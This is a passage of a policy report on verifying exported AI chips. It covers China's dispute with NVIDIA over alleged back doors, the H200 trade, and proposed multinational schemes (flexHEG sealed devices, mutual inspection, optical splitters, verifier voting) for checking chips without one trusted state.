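NVIDIA, BIS and any auditor BIS accredits all answer to the US government in some way. A Malaysian cloud company may tolerate this because it wants the chips. The Chinese government has openly objected, and its dispute with NVIDIA gives some idea of what a foreign state fears from checks built into a chip.

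### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed to stay within American export limits. The regulator said that NVIDIA's chips had serious security problems. It told the company to explain the risk of a back door, a hidden way into the chip, and to supply documents. In its notice, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and cited unnamed American experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The notice described no test of an H20 and named no specific flaw.

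Lawmakers had indeed proposed tracking in the Chip Security Act, which Huizenga introduced in May. But a bill that would require tracking in future exports is not evidence that existing chips contain it. If anything, it suggests that the lawmakers thought tracking was missing. The regulator has not shown that a back door exists. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors and published its wider case against kill switches a few days later, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the denial while the firmware is closed.

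TRT World reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA's work on location software had worsened the dispute, because the regulator suspected that such features could give the US access to secure systems. The software was optional then, but NVIDIA now requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. A Chinese official could fairly point out that a voluntary feature has become a condition of doing business, even if the agent does only what its published code specifies.

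### What China bought and what it turned away

Beijing effectively halted sales of the H20 around August 2025, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting. Huang said that NVIDIA's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. In December, President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, but NVIDIA had only 700,000 in stock. In January 2026, Chinese customs told its agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and officials warned technology companies not to buy it unless they had to.

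The American terms of sale gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. Under the conditions BIS published that month, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, a third party in the US had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country on their way to China. Ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy by May, but they held back after guidance from their own government. Beijing was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips passed through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

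This worry is easier to defend than the case against the H20, since anyone with a chip in hand could try to alter it. The buyer could use attestation on arrival to check whether someone had replaced NVIDIA's firmware on the way, but this would not reveal a change to the circuit board around the chip or a flaw in firmware that NVIDIA had signed. So a test meant to reassure American officials probably made the chip less acceptable to the importing country. A tester both governments had agreed on might have avoided part of the problem.

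By July 2026, China was considering whether to let Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested (Zafar 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by November, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

NVIDIA itself then stopped the supply. On 17 November, it said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the interim chief executive gave no reason. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought NVIDIA wanted to reassure regulators. The US still bars the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips from China altogether.

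It is hard to tell how much of China's policy comes from fear of back doors. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes a plan under which commercial companies could buy the H200 but the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure could not. A government that feared back doors would probably exclude roughly those buyers. But officials also considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips, which would greatly help Chinese chipmakers without improving security.

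Both motives are probably real, but better verification addresses only one. Even a verifier that China trusted completely would not reopen a market that Beijing was closing to protect its own industry.

### Hidden access, loss of service and disclosure

Foreign governments have at least three fears about American verification, and people often discuss them as one. A chip might secretly let outsiders in. Its owner might lose the use of the chip or the ability to prove that it is genuine. The checks might reveal where a country's chips are and what they do. NVIDIA and its supporters often answer that the monitoring agent is open source and that customers can run a verifier themselves. These measures address some of the fears much more than others.

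A Malaysian engineer can read the published code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, compile it and confirm that it only collects data. But this doesn't rule out hidden access through the closed firmware underneath, which has far more control over the chip. Local verification also does little to reassure a government that suspects NVIDIA itself, because a pass proves only that the chip is running what NVIDIA released.

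Publishing the agent's code doesn't reduce the fear of losing service. Local verification allows checks to continue during an outage or a dispute, but only until the stored reference values and status answers expire. A chip that fails a check today keeps working, so the fear is mainly about future operating licences and the supply of new chips, updates and repairs. Software running in Malaysia can't oblige an American company to keep supplying any of these.

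Both measures help limit disclosure. The code shows what the agent sends, and a local verifier can keep the full reports in the country. NVIDIA's status service would still receive queries about individual chips unless NVIDIA published a complete revocation list, as Intel does. Some disclosure will remain whatever the software does, because the purpose of requiring proof of location in an export licence is to make the owner reveal where the chip is. The governments can only negotiate how much detail the owner must give. For example, proof that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore reveals much less than a street address.

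China's complaint about the H20 was mostly about hidden access, which is the fear that these two measures do least to answer.

### Friendly states and the threat to buy elsewhere

Operators in countries on good terms with Washington have to accept an American verifier too, and some of their governments have their own uses for attestation results. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of powerful AI chips of American origin. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed alongside the US authorities. A Malaysian verifier could check chips for Malaysia's permits as well as for BIS.

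The European Commission has shown more concern about access to chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips some EU members could buy. The Commission said it was worried about the restrictions and described the EU as an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. The Trump administration later moved to rescind the rule. These positions concern permits and quotas, so they don't show whether a government would accept a foreign verdict on a chip in its own territory. But a state that objects to a quota may well object to an American agency checking its chips one by one.

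For cloud companies, the immediate cost comes from the conditions attached to the checks, such as NVIDIA's reported limit on Chinese clients. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a complaint that the limit "will definitely hurt business".

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in Townhall that such conditions will drive buyers to other suppliers. He cites a 1998 law, which he voted for, that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the regulations' name. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules, and by then the Defense and State Departments had concluded that they were harming American industry and security. Tiahrt adds that Huawei, the largest Chinese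 maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He wants Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill.

The satellite case shows that export conditions can create competitors, but the comparison depends on whether buyers have another supplier. The Decoder reported in January that Chinese companies could make chips for running AI models but lacked the technology to make chips for training large ones. Huawei's sales figures are also for China, where Washington bars sales of the best American chips and Beijing discourages companies from buying the rest, so they don't show that a Malaysian company would give up NVIDIA's chips to avoid a daily check. A company that switched might also end up with a Chinese verifier instead of an American one.

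The threat will become more credible as the alternatives improve. It is also stronger against some conditions than others. A buyer who would tolerate a signed report once a day might refuse a chip that stopped working whenever the US government declined to renew its licence.

### Designs without a single trusted state

Suppose that the US, China and a group of smaller countries wanted to check one another's AI chips and none of them would accept a verifier run by another. Researchers have proposed three ways to do it. One is to seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor that all the states have examined. Another is for the states to inspect one another's data centres and agree on the equipment inside. A third gives up on finding a processor that everyone trusts and has each state bring its own. The powers would fall as follows:

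| | Sealed device (flexHEG) | Mutual inspection | No shared processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects the hardware | An international body, the member states or both | Both states | Both states, for simple optical parts only |
| Who approves updates | Every approving state | Both states review shared code | Each state for its own devices; both for shared code |
| Who can block | Any approving state can block a new rule | Either state can withhold a key | Either state can halt an audit |
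| Can a refusal stop the chips? | Yes, in some versions | Only if the states add licences | No |
| How far it has got | Proposal | Some parts exist | Proposal that uses mostly ordinary parts |

### flexHEG: a sealed device with rules that states sign

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on a device instead of an organisation, because it is difficult to find an organisation that all the major powers would trust.

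The AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor. All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the chip's work. For example, it could state that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without giving the exact amount. If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

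Anyone could study the published design, but that wouldn't prove that the finished chips follow it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The paper also keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, because in some cases different parties may need to make them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two ways rival states could come to trust the device. The states could review an existing design, but commercial products are rarely secure enough. They could also develop a new one together and justify each design choice to one another, which would make it harder to insert a subtle back door. People have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards with such back doors.

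If the states could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs, such as Malaysia, could also trust the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. In an example Aarne and Petrie give, the duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%. Either maker could also lock the device by building in a deliberate error, so the arrangement would increase the fear of losing service while reducing the fear of hidden access.

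An international body, the member states separately, or both would watch the factories. They would also take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for thorough testing and imaging. If a factory had slipped 1,000 altered devices into its output, the chance of sampling at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With 5,000 altered devices, enough to equip the Malaysian data centre, the chance of detection rises to about 99%, assuming testers recognise an altered device when they have one. Each customer would also receive a random assortment of devices, so that a spy agency could not steer an altered batch to a chosen country. After the sale, inspectors would visit data centres at random to look for signs of tampering, because nobody expects the first enclosures to withstand a determined state.

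#### Who signs the updates

In the simplest design, the major states or groups of states, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers, each hold a signing key, and a device accepts new firmware or new rules only if all of them have signed. Each version of the firmware or rules expires after, say, three months. This prevents an owner from keeping old firmware with a known flaw, but all the devices lock if the approvers cannot agree on the next version.

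A single approver could then withhold approval and make demands of everyone else. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. With three approvers, any two could keep the devices running, but any two could also refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

Letting one approver extend the current version alone would remove that danger, but a state could then sign a stricter set of rules in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Attestation would expose this if the chips had to report their firmware version. The state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them somewhere secret.

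Aarne and Petrie suggest a more lenient rule for operating licences, under which a licence from any one of the major states might be enough to keep a chip running. A Malaysian hospital could then keep using its chips during a dispute with the United States, as long as another of those states licensed them. But any one of the states could also keep a smuggler's chips running, so it is hard to imagine BIS accepting the rule for export controls.

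Malaysia would probably not have its own key. Aarne and Petrie expect few approvers, because more signatures slow every change, and propose that smaller states share one key as a bloc. Malaysian officials would then have to win support within the bloc before they could stop a change.

Another protection is a baseline level of function that no update can remove. A device whose rules had expired would still allow small computations, so a disagreement between states wouldn't shut everything down. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be very hard to build into early versions.

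#### Would the states stay in?

If the chips only report violations, a state that sees a rival cheating can abandon the rules at once. Chips that enforce the rules would keep that state locked in, giving a rival that has secretly found a way around them a longer lead. The rival could also refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show why this matters. Two rivals are bound by an agreement on AI development that is worth 1 to each. Winning an unrestricted race would be worth *W*, and losing would be worth nothing. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *c*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *q*. It gains nothing by cheating as long as

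*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when *q* is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. Quick detection keeps *q* close to one half, so the agreement should hold. But the result is sensitive to figures that nobody can measure. If a government valued victory at 2, the limit would fall to about 0.56, and even a short head start might tempt it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable than those in which the chips enforce the rules.

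All this is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security.

### Mutual verification of hardware and code

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, are more doubtful about new mechanisms inside AI chips. Once a factory has made an advanced chip, nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. They therefore put more weight on the data centre around the chip and on simpler equipment, which two rival states could inspect or even manufacture together. Their scheme works roughly like this:

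1. Inspectors from both states confirm which machines are in the data centre and how they are connected.
2. Cameras and other sensors watch for tampering. The inspectors come back when the operator replaces equipment, when the other state demands a visit, and at random.
3. While the machines work, they produce cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that fixes what a piece of data was without revealing it.
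4. The operator later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
5. Software that both states have reviewed confirms that the data match the commitments and tests them against the agreed rules. Only the result leaves the building.

BIS would need only the first two steps to find out whether the Malaysian company still has its 5,000 GPUs. The remaining steps would help BIS learn things that location checks cannot show, such as whether a Chinese firm is training a large model on those GPUs over the internet.

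The commitments could come from the confidential computing features already in NVIDIA's chips. That would be quick, but the scheme would then depend on NVIDIA's keys, and NVIDIA didn't design these features on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Alternatively, new networking equipment could produce a commitment for all the data that passes through it. Harack and colleagues would like to use both methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems with unrelated keys.

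The hardware could also encrypt certain data, such as a finished AI model, with one key from the operator's state and one from the inspecting state, so that neither could read the data alone. If the checks gave inconsistent results, the inspecting state could delay handing over its key. The operator's chips would keep working, but it would have to wait for a model it had paid to train.

Harack and colleagues also point out that the inspecting state need not control the licences. Malaysia could host and control a licence server, as long as BIS could see every licence it issued. If Malaysia licensed a chip that had disappeared, BIS would know and could stop further exports, but it could not switch off the chips a hospital relies on. This arrangement addresses the fear of losing service better than any split of the signing key that leaves American agencies with a majority.

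They estimate that simple equipment outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, and that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments tried seriously. Confidential computing is already on the market. The networking equipment still needs research, and the neutral data centre doesn't yet have a detailed plan. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be secure against a capable state, so the neutral one would have to be better protected than any that exists. American and Soviet teams jointly developed ways to verify nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which is some precedent for rivals working together on such equipment.

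### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Nuclear inspectors have tried for decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, but they have succeeded only with very simple devices. Some AI verification researchers conclude that states should stop trying. They propose a system that compares results from each state's own processors, so that no state has to trust another's.

This design relies on a passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre-optic cable into two identical beams. Both states can take one apart and see that it contains no electronics. In the data centre, one beam goes to its normal destination and the other to the inspecting state's device, which sends out only short fingerprints of the traffic. The operator puts another splitter on the device's outgoing line, calculates the same fingerprints and can tell at once if the device is sending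 anything else.

Later, the inspecting state picks some of the fingerprints at random. The operator must produce the matching data in an isolated room, where each side's computer repeats the calculation and applies the rules. If the two computers' results differ, no result leaves the room until someone finds out why. Harack and colleagues raise a similar idea as a question for research, with a third device from a neutral country and an automatic alarm if the three devices' results don't match.

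Random selection keeps the cost down. If one job in 1,000 broke the rules, 3,000 random checks would find at least one violation with a probability of

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%,

however many millions of jobs the data centre ran.

Of the three designs, this one gives a suspicious government the least to fear, because the inspecting state cannot stop any chips and sees only data that the operator has also seen leave the building. But it has two large gaps. It covers only data centres that the inspectors know about, so someone still has to track chips from the factory onward. A mismatch may also be an innocent fault, because AI calculations can give slightly different answers on different equipment unless the operator records exactly how they ran. Splitters and devices that copy network traffic are ordinary products, but nobody has built the complete system.

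### Voting among three verifiers

States that wanted a simpler design could each run an ordinary verifier and count the votes. Suppose BIS, a Malaysian agency and a Singaporean agency all check the same chips, and each verifier works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others.

If a chip needs a pass from all three, every verifier has to be working. The probability of that is

0.99³ ≈ 0.970, or 97.0%.

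If two passes are enough, the check is possible when all three are working or when exactly one is down:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997, or 99.97%.

The rule also decides who has power over the chip:

| Passes needed | Availability | Time lost in a year | Who can block a chip | Who can approve a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 97.0% | 260 hours | Any one verifier | Only all three together |
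| Two of three | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | Any two together | Any two together |
| One of three | 99.9999% | 32 seconds | Only all three together | Any one verifier |

A single verifier would be down for about 88 hours a year. If three governments each ran a verifier and a chip needed approval from all three, downtime would triple and each government would have a veto. Requiring approval from any two would cut downtime to less than a thirtieth of a single verifier's, and no government could approve or block a chip alone.

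These figures flatter the two-of-three rule, because the verifiers would not be independent. All three would need NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status answers. If both of those services worked 99.9% of the time and the verifiers kept no stored copies, the availability would be

0.999² × 0.9997 ≈ 0.998, or 99.8%.

The verifiers would be down for about 20 hours a year, nearly all of it because of outages at NVIDIA. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate by mistake, all three verifiers would wrongly fail the chip. Voting protects against a dishonest or broken verifier, but not against an error in data they all share.

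Political independence matters as much. If a close American ally, rather than Singapore, ran the third verifier, Washington might count on two votes. China would probably see a panel of BIS, Japan and the Netherlands as a single verifier. A country that joins such a scheme should therefore care more about who the other members are than about the number of votes.

BIS also would not let two foreign agencies decide whether an American export licence stays in force. A more realistic design would have the three agencies vote on the facts, such as whether the chip is genuine and answered from within range of Singapore, and let each government decide how to respond. BIS could still refuse the Malaysian company's next licence after losing the vote, but it would have to do so despite a published finding that the chip had passed.
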